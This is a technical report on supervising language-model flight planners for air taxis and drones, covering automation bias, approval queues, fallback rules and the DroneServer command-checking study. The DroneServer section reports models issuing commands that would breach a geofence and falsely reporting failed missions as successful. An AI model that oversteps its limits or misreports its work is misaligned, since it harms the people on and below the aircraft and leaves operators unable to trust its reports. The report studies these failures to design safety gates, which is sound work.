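A supervisor may be in a similar position. Most poor plans still end in a normal landing, so a supervisor who approves one may never find out that it was poor. But the questions were deliberately difficult. In a preliminary test, students got only 47% of them right, about the same as guessing. A trained supervisor should know much more about airspace and weather.

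Experts seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field, and three studies of experts doing realistic tasks found only weak bias.

In an identification task described in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Rejecting a good plan to use pad B does little harm while pad A is available, but it could be dangerous if B is the only free pad.

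*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure made pathologists rely more on an AI's advice, while professional experience made them rely on it less. An air taxi supervisor would be experienced but also under time pressure, and none of these experiments shows which would matter more.

Supervisors can also lose alertness when they have too little to do. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially if they remain responsible for the outcome. The FAA chapter states that people cannot stay aware of a system's condition passively, and that less involvement may slow their response in an emergency. Neogi and colleagues note that the evidence shows people are poor at passive monitoring, not at monitoring in general. Giving supervisors regular, meaningful work may therefore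 help more than telling them to pay attention.

The experiments on advice suggest which measures are worth trying:

| Measure | Did it help? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on whether the advice was right | Yes. An always-wrong model persuaded people 21% of the time instead of 48% | Jones and colleagues, reasoning questions |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Yes. It reduced over-reliance | Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* |
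| Making corrections easy | Probably. People corrected fewer wrong suggestions when it took extra effort | An experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| A short recommendation instead of a conversation | Partly. It was less persuasive, whether right or wrong | Jones and colleagues |
| Explanations | Mixed. They can increase over-reliance, but reduce it if the advice is easy to check | Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* |
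| Repeated use without feedback | No. People did not learn to distrust a model that was always wrong | Jones and colleagues |

For the diversion, the screen could show the closure, the aircraft's energy and the available vertiports, and ask the supervisor to choose a vertiport before revealing the planner's choice. A supervisor can quickly check a map that shows the route beside the no-fly zone, but not a persuasive paragraph from the planner. In training, operators could provide the missing feedback by mixing known bad plans with good ones and revealing the answers afterwards. These are reasonable guesses from other fields and would need testing with air taxi supervisors.

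### How long does an answer take?

Even a supervisor with perfect judgement may answer too late because other requests came first. Queueing theory can estimate how often this happens. Suppose a reviewer can handle *μ* = 2 requests a minute on average, or one every 30 seconds, and new requests arrive at an average rate of *λ* a minute. If arrivals are random and handling times vary randomly (technically, if both follow exponential distributions), the share of answers that take longer than *t* minutes is

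exp(−(*μ* − *λ*)*t*).

This time includes both the wait and the review itself, and the average is 1 / (*μ* − *λ*) minutes. Saephan and Sadler used the same model for radio calls. For the three definitions of high risk, it gives:

| Requests a minute | Share of time busy | Average time to answer | Longer than 1 minute | Longer than 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 38 seconds | 20% | 1% |
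| 1.2 | 60% | 75 seconds | 45% | 9% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 minutes | 82% | 55% |

The delay grows much faster than the number of requests. A 50% increase, from 1.2 to 1.8 requests a minute, makes the average answer take four times as long. At 1.8 requests a minute, more than half the answers would arrive after the 3 minutes the air taxi can spare before turning for A. Even at 0.4 requests a minute, one answer in five takes longer than a minute, mostly because some reviews are slow.

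Measures that improve judgement can lengthen the queue. If deciding before seeing the advice lengthened the average review from 30 to 40 seconds, *μ* would fall to 1.5. At 1.2 requests a minute, the share of answers that take longer than a minute would rise from 45% to 74%. At 1.8 requests a minute, the queue would keep growing because requests would arrive faster than the reviewer could answer them. If two reviewers split the 1.2 requests a minute evenly and each averaged 30 seconds a review, the share would fall to 25%.

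The reviewer may also have to handle radio calls. With twelve aircraft, these would take 80% of the reviewer's time at Saephan and Sadler's rate, and approval requests would fill the remaining 20% even under the narrowest definition of high risk, so one person could not do both jobs. With Boeing's three aircraft, radio calls would take about 21% of the time at the same rate per aircraft, and 27 approval requests an hour would take another 23%. The total of 44% is just inside the range that Saephan and Sadler cite, which suggests that three aircraft are manageable on an ordinary day, even with a broad definition of high risk.

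### When many requests arrive at once

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but a storm or a closed vertiport affects many aircraft at once. Suppose a vertiport closes while six air taxis are on their way to it, and all six requests reach an idle reviewer together. If each review takes 30 seconds on average, the sixth answer arrives after an average of 3 minutes. On average, about 67% of the six answers take longer than one minute, and 16% take longer than three. If the reviewer received only 24 requests in that hour, including these six, the formula would give 20% and 1%, because it uses only the average arrival rate.

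The real delays would probably be even longer. Each decision gets harder as the remaining pads fill up, so reviews take longer. Feasibility checks also expire while plans wait for review, and a plan that fails its repeat check goes back to the planner, which sends the reviewer a new request.

When many approval requests arrive at once, people can answer too late. This happened with Waymo's driverless cars on 20 December 2025, when a blackout cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service in the area and told the cars to pull over.

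Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called Waymo's trouble during a large power cut an "operational management failure", apparently not a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). Waymo had introduced human confirmations early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. It then gave the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. An air taxi operator may also need to revise its definition of high risk as its fleet grows, and should test the new definition on a simulated closure as well as an average day.

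The order in which reviewers answer requests also matters. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out in an analysis that some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. It warned that this is difficult if the system treats each vehicle independently. Air taxis would similarly compete for landing pads. If B has one free pad, a reviewer who answers requests in the order they come in may give it to an aircraft that could have reached A, leaving none for one that could not.

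## What should the aircraft do when no answer comes?

However an operator defines high risk, some approvals will come late, especially when one closure produces several requests at once, so designers must decide before take-off what the aircraft will do if nobody answers.

The aircraft can't distinguish between a supervisor who is busy, one who has missed the request and one whose approval never got through. A regular test signal can reveal a broken radio link, but not whether anyone is looking at the screen. Silence therefore needs one fixed meaning. For the diversion to vertiport B, the safest rule is that no answer by the deadline means no approval, and the aircraft flies its fallback.

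### Which default is safe?

| Default | When it works | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the last approved plan | The request was only for an improvement, such as a shorter route | The old plan has failed, for example because the destination has closed |
| Hold | An answer is likely within seconds and the battery has energy to spare | Energy is low, or other aircraft are holding in the same airspace |
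| Divert to a prepared site | The site is free and within reach | Another aircraft has taken the pad, or the wind has risen |
| Return to the departure point | The flight has just begun | The aircraft has gone too far, or the next flight has taken the pad |
| Land at once | A fault leaves no time for anything else and the ground below is clear | People, traffic or water are below |

Before sending a request, the software should attach a default action for the aircraft to take if nobody answers. The right default depends on the request, even among requests made at the same moment. An air taxi that has asked for a shorter route can stay on the longer one while it has no answer. But if its destination has closed, staying on course would take it to a vertiport where it can't land.

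The feasibility check should test holding like any other action, because an air taxi that circles for a minute has a minute less to reach a pad. Holding needs particular care because it can look like doing nothing.

### How long can the air taxi wait?

Let *E* be the usable energy in minutes of cruise, *T* the time needed to reach the fallback site, *m* a safety margin, and *k* the rate at which waiting uses energy compared with cruising. If the aircraft stays about the same distance from the site, it can wait for

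*t* = (*E* − *T* − *m*) / *k*.

The air taxi has 8 minutes of usable energy and needs 5 to reach vertiport A. With a margin of 0.5 minutes, it can circle for 2.5 minutes if circling uses as much energy as cruising. If it hovers, and hovering uses energy twice as fast, it can wait 1.25 minutes. The factor of two is an assumption, and an operator would have to measure the actual factor for its own aircraft.

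For a reviewer who handles two requests a minute, the queue formula from the previous section gives the share of answers that would miss each deadline. The last column assumes the 30-knot headwind, which makes the flight to A take 6.7 minutes.

| Requests a minute | Circling (2.5 minutes) | Hovering (1.25 minutes) | Circling, headwind on the way to A (0.83 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2% | 13.5% | 26% |
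| 1.2 | 13.5% | 37% | 51% |
| 1.8 | 61% | 78% | 85% |

At 1.2 requests a minute, about one in seven requests with this deadline would end in the fallback even if the aircraft circled. The fallback would then be a routine part of the service, so it has to be as safe as the plans that people approve. More answers come late when requests arrive in bursts. If six air taxis with the same deadline send requests to an idle reviewer at the same time, on average 25% of the answers come after 2.5 minutes and 59% after 1.25 minutes.

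The supervisor's deadline has to be earlier than the aircraft's, because the answer must reach the aircraft and the feasibility check must run again. If these steps take 10 seconds, the countdown on the screen should start at 2 minutes 20 seconds. It should also change whenever the wind or the energy estimate changes. Ordinary code should run the countdown, since language models have mistimed actions in simulated drone flights.

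The air taxi could also start towards A at once and turn back if the supervisor approves B. It would then reach A with 3 minutes to spare instead of half a minute, but B might go out of reach. If the two vertiports lie in opposite directions, each minute of flight towards A uses a minute of energy and adds a minute to the trip back. B is 4.1 minutes away at the start, so it stays within reach for (8 − 4.1 − 0.5) / 2 = 1.7 minutes. At 1.2 requests a minute, 26% of answers would come too late for B, compared with 13.5% if the aircraft circled. That increase is reasonable in exchange for a larger reserve of time at A. If the vertiports lie in much the same direction, the aircraft gives up very little by flying towards both while it waits.

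### What must a fallback satisfy, and who approves it?

A fallback starts when nobody is supervising the decision, so it has to meet three conditions beforehand.

First, the operator must prepare and check the fallback plan in advance. It should pass the same rule check and feasibility confirmation as the plan it replaces. Second, it must remain feasible throughout the wait. If A's last pad fills up after one minute, the aircraft can't wait for the 2.5-minute deadline and needs another site immediately.

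Third, the fallback must not depend on the language model or the data link. The aircraft should store it on board and fly it with conventional software. If the language model had to write the fallback on the spot, the misunderstanding that spoiled the main plan could spoil the fallback too. If the aircraft needed a message from the ground to begin the fallback, a broken link would block both the approval and the fallback.

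A person can still approve the fallback, but has to do so in advance. Before take-off, the operator could approve a short list of vertiports and routes, with limits on wind and energy, and a fixed rule for choosing among them. The supervisor's screen would show the current choice, and the supervisor could replace it with another checked plan until the deadline.

The National Academies' *Advancing Aerial Mobility* (2020), a US expert report, supports this division of work. It argues that automated systems need the authority to act without human oversight because help may otherwise come too late. It recommends starting with well-established emergency procedures, which engineers can encode and certify. It warns that when no procedure fits, neither software nor a pilot learning on the spot can guarantee a correct response.

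The hardest case is when A fills up and only the unapproved B is within reach. Refusing to go to B without approval would then be the most dangerous choice. A pilot has emergency authority under section 91.3 of the US flight rules. An operator without a pilot on board has to decide in advance whether software may use B in such an emergency, and record that decision in the fallback plan.

### What happens to a late answer?

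Suppose the air taxi circles for the full 2.5 minutes and then turns for A with 5.5 minutes of usable energy left. If B lies in the opposite direction, the aircraft can still turn back and keep its half-minute margin for another 27 seconds. If approval to fly to B arrives a minute after the turn, the flight would use all of the margin and part of the reserve.

Each request should carry an identifying number and an expiry time, and the aircraft should use its onboard clock to determine whether an answer is in time. A late approval should have no effect. If B still looks better, the system can check the route to B from the aircraft's new position and submit it as a new request while the aircraft continues to A. A late refusal needs no action because the aircraft has already abandoned B.

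A warning that A is on fire is new information, not a late answer, so it must reach the aircraft at any time. The supervisor also needs to know at once that the fallback has begun. Otherwise, they may believe the aircraft is heading to B and give its pad at A to someone else.

### Keeping several landing places within reach

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, dealt with the same kind of delay, but their drone waited for a language model instead of a person. Their system, AESOP, works in three steps:

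1. A small, fast model compares the current scene with scenes from ordinary flights and raises an alert if nothing similar is on record.
2. A larger language model decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, chooses one of several prepared recoveries.
3. While the larger model works, control software keeps all the recoveries offered to it possible.

For the third step, the software computes a path to each recovery site and requires all the paths to share their first *K* time steps, where *K* is the longest the language model may take to answer. The drone can fly this shared part without committing to a site, and in practice it usually slows down while doing so. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone stays within its physical limits and reaches the chosen site, provided that the model of its motion is right and the answer arrives within *K*.

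In 500 simulated scenarios with a small delivery drone, where the language model had 1.5 seconds to answer, AESOP always reached the site the model chose. A planner that prepared a fallback but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that looked for a path only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%. These figures show the value of planning for the delay but don't measure how well the model chose. In a separate test with written descriptions of air taxi flights, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

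The guarantee no longer holds if the answer takes longer than *K*. On the team's drone computer, queries took an average of 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4. Those models are now old, but human supervisors can still exceed the limit because their response time has no firm upper bound. Sinha and colleagues left open whether software could choose the fallback when time runs out. An air taxi that waits for a person needs a rule for making that choice, as well as AESOP's shared path.

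### Preparing the fallback before the alarm

FORTRESS, a later system from the same research group, moves the slow reasoning ahead of the emergency (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*). People first describe a type of refuge in words, such as an empty flat roof. During normal flight, a model that reads images and text finds matching places in the camera picture, and the system stores their coordinates. Another model lists possible dangers, such as people nearby or high temperatures. Once an alarm sounds, faster software checks locations against that list and computes a path.

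| Step | When it happens | Average time on the test drone |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing points | Before the alarm | 5.8 seconds |
| List possible dangers | Before the alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model |
| Calibrate the danger check | Before the alarm | 3.9 to 5.4 seconds |
| Check for danger | After the alarm | 0.01 seconds |
| Compute a path | After the alarm | 1.3 seconds |

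The first three steps would take 13 to 27 seconds if done one after another. An air taxi flying at 120 knots would cover 0.8 to 1.7 kilometres in that time.

In a city simulator, FORTRESS produced safe plans for landing on a roof more than 90% of the time. Ganai and colleagues compared it with adapted versions of two other systems, AESOP and Safe-Lang, which both used FORTRESS's method of finding landing points. The adapted AESOP avoided physical collisions but planned routes close to a fire engine and a rooftop party. The adapted Safe-Lang kept 4 metres from every object it recognised and often found no route. FORTRESS failed when every roof had something dangerous on it. A small real drone also landed on a model roof garden and avoided a burning building, but this demonstration did not measure reliability.

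FORTRESS's fast danger check had a better average score than the language model o4-mini but missed more hazards. With data from a walking robot on a building site, the best version of the check recognised 82% of unsafe scenes and correctly passed 98% of safe ones. The language model, which took 2.7 seconds per answer in a timing test, recognised all the unsafe scenes but passed only 70% of the safe ones. For an air taxi about to land, missing a hazard is worse than rejecting a safe site, so other sensors still need to check the landing site.

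FORTRESS suits an air taxi better than AESOP in one respect, because its new landing places don't have to come from a fixed list. But the image model sometimes proposes unsafe places, and a roof that was empty when the system stored it may be occupied when the aircraft needs it. An operator could have people approve the model's suggestions before take-off, but that wouldn't help if a roof filled up later. The method also keeps fixed distances from dangers and doesn't account for wind, which an air taxi's fallback would have to take into account.

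### Can software compute a safe landing path in seconds?

Even with landing places prepared, the aircraft still needs a path to one from wherever it is. Tekaslan and Atkins (2026), in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, simulated 1,000 engine failures in a Cessna 182, a small airplane, near Washington, DC. Their planner, which uses no language model, ranks six airports by how easily the aircraft can glide there, the wind, the runway's size and the likely disruption to other traffic. It then searches for a path that spends little time in busy airspace.

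The map of busy airspace combines helicopter routes and no-fly zones with recorded flights from 29 January 2025, the day of the fatal collision over Washington. Tekaslan and Atkins measured risk in seconds of exposure to the busiest kind of airspace. In each case, they compared the search with the least risky Dubins path, which joins straight lines and turns of a fixed radius.

| Result, counting airspace risk only | Search | Dubins path |
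|---|---|---|
| Cases with no solution, of 1,000 | 18 | 7 |
| Average exposure | 3.9 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Highest exposure | 49 seconds | 89 seconds |
| Clearly lower risk, of the 975 cases that both solved | 621 | 95 |

When the search found a path to the first-choice airport, it took 2.9 seconds on average and 28 seconds at most. Tekaslan and Atkins set a limit of 3 seconds, about the time the Cessna takes to steady after the engine fails. Within that limit, the search found a clearly safer path 62% of the time, or 36% when it also had to avoid densely populated areas. When it considered airspace risk alone, and including cases in which it had to try other airports, the search took 15.8 seconds on average and more than 4 minutes at most, longer than our air taxi could circle.

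The Dubins method takes well under a second, so the aircraft can adopt its simple path immediately and switch if the search finds a better one in time. Tekaslan and Atkins also suggest computing paths before the flight for many points along the route, which would suit an air taxi with little time to spare. Their results don't transfer directly, because they simulated a gliding airplane, assumed a known, steady wind, and guaranteed that at least one airport was within reach, a condition an air taxi's fallback has to prove continuously.

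### Fallbacks already in use

Small drones commonly have a lost-link procedure. If the control signal disappears, the drone hovers, lands or returns to its take-off point, depending on the setting. Boeing's pre-programmed procedures for a failed radio link serve the same purpose. Such procedures set the aircraft's response to getting no answer before the flight. If the route is published, controllers can also clear traffic out of the way even though they can't contact the aircraft.

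If the air taxi has lost its link, rather than just not received an answer, no approval can arrive until the link returns. Circling until the deadline would mostly waste energy, so the air taxi should wait only long enough to rule out a brief dropout, then begin the fallback.

Garmin's Autoland is a certified product with a much more complete fallback. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can start automatically if the cabin loses pressure or the system determines that the pilot is incapacitated. It then selects an airport, flies there, broadcasts its intentions and lands. According to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, more than 1,700 aircraft carry it.

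Garmin Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) includes Garmin's statement confirming the activation and successful landing. The King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers, and lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The aircraft's operator told King Air Magazine that the pilots put on oxygen masks and the automatic systems took over. The pilots were conscious and could have switched Autoland off, but they left it on because they faced ice, cloud and mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed.

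*Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (ABC News, 2025) reports that, according to the FAA, the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control. A fallback that needed permission from the ground might therefore not have started. Autoland correctly detected the pressure loss, but the aircraft falsely broadcast "pilot incapacitation" as the reason for the landing. An air taxi should announce only what its software can verify, for example "no approval received, diverting to A".

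Autoland's success in one emergency doesn't establish how often it would fail. That flight also had advantages that an air taxi may lack. Its crew was ready to take over, and one of its messages announced a landing in 19 minutes, more than twice the usable time in our example.

### Waymo's cars waited

The San Francisco power cut showed that a rule of waiting for an answer, which causes little trouble when answers are quick, can hold up driverless cars when requests surge. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator in a filing that its cars wait until remote staff answer their confirmation requests, which usually happens promptly. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their normal level, and some cars stood waiting for replies at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. Waymo suspended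 the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops and that some may not have needed staff assistance, so the total does not show how many requests for help went unanswered. It also counts stops rather than cars, although SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled.

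The cars' passengers could wait, but the delay also affected emergency services. SFCTA reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. The city's emergency managers could not get through to Waymo either. Their director told a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco that they called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, according to the same hearing, but declined to say how many cars each handled.

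The shortest stop in Waymo's count is two minutes. An air taxi that hovered that long would miss its 1.25-minute deadline and, unlike a car, could not be towed away.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests for remote assistance, and staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars in that region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights, according to a Waymo product director quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This prevents the queue but removes a human check during an unusual event. For air taxis, a similar regional instruction could announce a vertiport's closure and activate fallbacks that people had already approved, but it should not let the planner's new routes through without review.

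### When everyone falls back to the same vertiport

A fallback that works for one aircraft may fail when six use it at once. Suppose six air taxis are bound for a closed vertiport, each with 8 minutes of usable energy and 5 minutes from landing site A, which has two free pads. Each aircraft checks A separately and finds a free pad, so every fallback looks feasible and all six set off for A.

Two of the six aircraft land at A first. If clearing a pad takes 4 minutes, the next two wait 4 minutes and the last two wait 8. Even if all six left for A immediately, they could circle there for only 2.5 minutes before using their margins and then their energy reserves. If they waited for approval until the deadline first, they could circle for only half a minute. Identical deadlines would also bring them to A at the same time, so a sensible system would send some of them early.

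Such crowding is likely because the same sites look best to everyone. In Tekaslan and Atkins' simulations, two of the six airports received 592 of the 1,000 emergency landings. Each simulated airplane flew without other traffic, so the result doesn't measure congestion, and the shares would change with the area studied. But it shows how a sensible ranking can send most aircraft to a few sites when it doesn't account for aircraft already heading there.

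The feasibility check should therefore confirm that A has reserved a pad for this aircraft at its arrival time, not just that a pad is free. The vertiport has to keep the reservation if the link fails, because the aircraft may be relying on it and unable to report that. The system should also assign pads jointly, keeping those at A for the aircraft that cannot reach anywhere else.

According to Waymo's first account, the company told its cars to pull over, then brought them back to the depots in waves. Air taxis can't pull over in the air to wait their turn, so they need enough landing places from the start.

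Reserving a spare pad for every flight would be expensive. With 20 air taxis in the air, five bound for each of four vertiports, the operator would need 20 spare pads. If it planned for only one closure at a time, five reachable spare pads at the other vertiports would be enough. Two simultaneous closures would require ten, and a storm over the whole city could close all four vertiports. The operator has to choose which of these events to prepare for, then limit departures to the number of aircraft the remaining pads can take.

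## What happened when language models flew drones behind such checks?

Almost all tests of language models behind such checks use small drones, and most of the flights are simulated. The largest test is Ramos Silva and Burke's study of DroneServer, software that gives a language model functions for controlling a drone, such as taking off or going to a given point. The model usually runs in its provider's cloud, while conventional autopilot software on the drone keeps it stable. Every command from the model goes through DroneServer, which can refuse it.

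Ramos Silva and Burke scored 1,037 trials, in each of which one model flew one mission once. Of these, 863 came from eleven core models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (counting one model twice, with and without reasoning). These models flew eight simulated missions, five times each on two widely used autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. The remaining trials tested more models, a mission with a map service, long missions and, in 27 cases, real quadcopters.

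The verdicts come from recorded telemetry, the server's log and the captured command traffic, none of which the model could alter. The researchers kept the model's closing report separate so they could compare it with what the drone did.

### The order of the checks

DroneServer checks each command in a fixed order:

1. The sender must have logged in and have permission to issue this kind of command.
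2. The state of the aircraft must allow it.
3. The server looks up how dangerous the command is.
4. It refuses commands that arrive too often.
5. Destructive commands, such as cutting the motors, need a one-time confirmation code.
6. Altitude, speed and coordinates must lie within set limits.
7. The target, or the whole of an uploaded mission, must stay inside the geofence.
8. Any remaining preconditions must hold.

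Each refusal sent to the model includes the rule it broke and a suggested fix. If the checks themselves produce an error, the server blocks the command.

Recovery commands face fewer checks. An emergency command to land or return to the launch point needs no code and has no rate limit. When telemetry is out of date, the server refuses commands that start a movement but still accepts those that bring the drone back. An air taxi's gates need a similar exception, because blocking the diversion to vertiport A during a sensor fault would make the fault more dangerous.

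The limits and the geofence act as a simple rule check, and the checks on the aircraft's state cover a small part of feasibility confirmation. No person approves any step in this sequence.

### Did any drone leave its zone?

In one mission, the order was to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the geofence. No drone left the permitted zone in 110 simulated trials. The models declined in 48 trials and issued the command in the other 62, and the server blocked it every time. Ramos Silva and Burke also flew this mission through an older server that has no geofence, and the drone left the zone in 9 of 30 trials, so an operator can't rely on the model to decline such an order.

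The 62 refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because any working geofence would reject a target 50 kilometres away, and the same code gives the same answer each time. A route that cuts through the corner of a zone, as o4-mini's did in the FRAMe test, would be a harder test. DroneServer's fence is also two-dimensional, and a command from a different ground station would bypass the server.

During testing, Ramos Silva and Burke found that their altitude check could have hidden a geofence breach, and they fixed the check in August 2026. Checking code therefore needs testing too, although ordinary code is much easier to test than a language model.

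Confirmations returned through the model did not restrain a manipulated model, so Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a separate channel to a person, such as a button the operator presses. They have not yet built this channel. For the air taxi, the supervisor's approval should likewise go directly from the supervisor's console to the gate, bypassing the planner.

### Can a language model keep time?

The routine missions are simple, such as flying 60 metres north and landing, flying a square, or changing an autopilot setting. The models did well on them in simulation until the researchers also scored a ten-second hold:

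| Six routine missions, 11 models | ArduPilot | PX4 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of pass rates, hold not scored | 75.9–100% | 60–100% |
| Models that passed at least 90%, hold not scored | 8 | 7 |
| Models that passed at least 90%, hold scored | 1 | 3 |

In the first mission, the drone was supposed to climb to 20 metres, hold for about ten seconds and land. The original score covered only the height and the landing, and all 110 trials passed. But the drone held for between 8 and 12 seconds in only 26 trials. It moved on too early in 53 and waited too long in 31, with holds ranging from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds.

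The models mistimed the hold because they have no clock. A model can wait only by calling another function, such as a status request, and the median turn takes 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model. Four requests at 2 seconds each would produce an 8-second hold. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend adding a time stamp to every telemetry reply and a timed wait function to the server, so that ordinary code tracks the time.

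DroneServer's checks add a median of only 0.12 milliseconds to a command, so an operator can check every command with little delay. That figure covers only the decision to refuse a command, not the time it takes to stop the aircraft. At 120 knots, an air taxi would travel less than a centimetre during the checks but 37 to 191 metres during one model turn, and there is no upper limit on how long a turn can take. An operator should therefore not rely on the model for collision avoidance.

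### Failed flights that the models called successes

Of the 1,037 trials, 124 failed, and in 62 of those the model reported a successful mission to the operator. Ramos Silva and Burke read all 62 transcripts to find out why.

| Origin of the false report | Flights |
|---|---|
| The server wrongly reported that the mission was complete | 5 |
| The server sent a true message that read like completion | 23 |
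| Nothing from the server supported the claim | 34 |

The misleading message was usually the word "success", which the server returned when it accepted a movement command, before the drone had moved. Models treated this as confirmation that the drone had arrived, so they sent the next command without checking. This was the largest category of failure, with 20 trials. In another case, a model reported its mission complete while giving a position 1,209 metres from the launch point.

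Even if every successful flight ended with a report of success, about 6% of all such reports would be false. The same confusion could arise over an air taxi's landing pad if Vertiport B acknowledged a request before reserving a pad. The planner might then tell the supervisor that the pad is reserved. The supervisor's screen should therefore show the reservation status from the vertiport's records. Ramos Silva and Burke similarly conclude that the component that tracks a mission should report whether it is complete.

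The models handled clear refusals much better. In 27 routine trials, the server rejected at least one command for breaking a limit or another rule, and the model still completed the mission in 22 of them.

### How reliable are the pass rates?

Ramos Silva and Burke disclose that they changed some of the scoring and repaired faults in their server after many trials. They then reflew trials that had failed or been cut off, but never replaced a pass. This raises the pass rate even if the repairs make no difference, because results vary from one run to the next.

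Extra flights show how much reflying failed trials could raise the recorded pass rate. Of 17 trials that had passed and were flown again, 14 passed the second time. If the true pass rate is 82%, as those flights suggest, and every failure gets one more attempt, the recorded rate would be about 97%. Of 49 PX4 trials that failed before one repair, 22 passed when reflown, 20 failed again and 7 had no valid repeat. Some of the 22 may have passed by luck.

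The researchers also built the server, wrote the tests and ran them, and no outside group has checked the work. The pass rates for the reflown missions are therefore best read as upper estimates. The findings of mistimed holds and false reports are more convincing, because most of the changes favoured the models.

### When is a model better than a script?

On fixed tasks, a short program with no language model outperformed the models. It passed all eight missions it flew on ArduPilot and all 40 of its runs on PX4 after the server repairs. It was also faster and kept exact time.

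The models were more useful when the prompt left out the destination. In one simulated mission, the model had to use a map service to find the nearest hospital, fly there and return. In the first scored round, 27 trials failed. After the researchers repaired three server faults, the models passed 37 of 51 trials. But conventional software can plan the flight once the model has identified the hospital, and Han and colleagues recommend dividing the work this way.

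DroneServer's missions did not include ambiguous instructions or changes of plan in flight, the situations for which Sadik and colleagues want a language model in an air taxi.

Long missions also went better with conventional software in charge. A model supervising a survey with sixteen waypoints passed three of nine simulated trials. A different survey, for which the server held the plan, lasted 37.8 minutes and finished even though the script that started it was disconnected for four minutes. The server stayed in contact with the drone, so this doesn't show what would happen if an air taxi lost its link to the ground.

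*Selective Agentic Recovery for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for using a model. Local software flies a simulated drone and consults a remote language model only when it needs help, for example at a blocked passage. The model chooses from a list of prepared recovery actions, and the local software checks the choice before the drone acts on it. If the reply is late or invalid, the local software carries on without it.

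| When the system consulted the model | Successes in 40 difficult runs |
|---|---|
| Never | 2 |
| Once | 30 |
| At regular intervals, three times on average | 25 |
| When handwritten rules detected trouble | 39 |
| When a trained score and fixed rules detected trouble | 38 |

Calling the language model more often did not help. With regular calls, the remote service failed in nine runs, and the scoring counts any such run as a failure. The handwritten rules worked as well as the trained score and are easier to inspect. The only alternative tested without a language model was one trained local controller, and a conventional planner designed to escape dead ends might also have done well.

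### What happens after a refusal?

DroneServer mostly just refuses a bad command. A hovering drone can wait while the model tries again, but an air taxi bound for a closed vertiport needs another place to land. Other systems do more after a refusal, though their responses would not always suit an air taxi.

*PEACE*, from June 2026, asks the model for a complete plan in one call, and ordinary software then carries out the steps. Before each movement, a separate check compares it with an altitude band and a geofence around the take-off point. The researchers tried 108 prompts in simulation, including eight meant to violate the safety limits. They give no success rates, but describe three kinds of failure:

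- The model writes a plan that breaks the required format or one of the mission rules. Validation catches it, and the system either asks for a new plan or gives up.
- The camera software cannot find an object or is unsure of its position. If this continues, the model's plans become useless.
- The safety check cancels a movement, and the whole mission fails as a result.

*PEACE* resets a forbidden altitude to the nearest permitted one. If an air taxi's gate did the same, the corrected plan would have to go through feasibility confirmation again, because a helicopter might be flying at the new altitude. *PEACE* also plans the whole mission in advance, so it handles obstacles that appear on the way poorly.

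*SkySim* makes its simulated drones hold position if the model's reply is late, malformed or would send them outside the geofence. Separate software adjusts the drones' speeds 20 times a second to keep them apart. The model took about 34 seconds on average to plan for the smallest group and 50 seconds for 30 drones. Some replies took more than 100 seconds. In the earlier example, an air taxi could hover for only 75 seconds before leaving for vertiport A, so the slowest replies would come too late.

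*Hallucination-Aware Generative Pretrained Transformer for Cooperative Aerial Mobility Control* (Ahn, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeGPT, a system in which GPT-4o assigns ten delivery drones to parts of a city and a smaller model plans their routes. A filter trained by trial and error replaces actions that would drain the battery or send a drone to the same customer twice. In simulation, the system made 100% of its deliveries and used 61.1% of the battery on average with the filter, compared with 98% and 76.4% without it.

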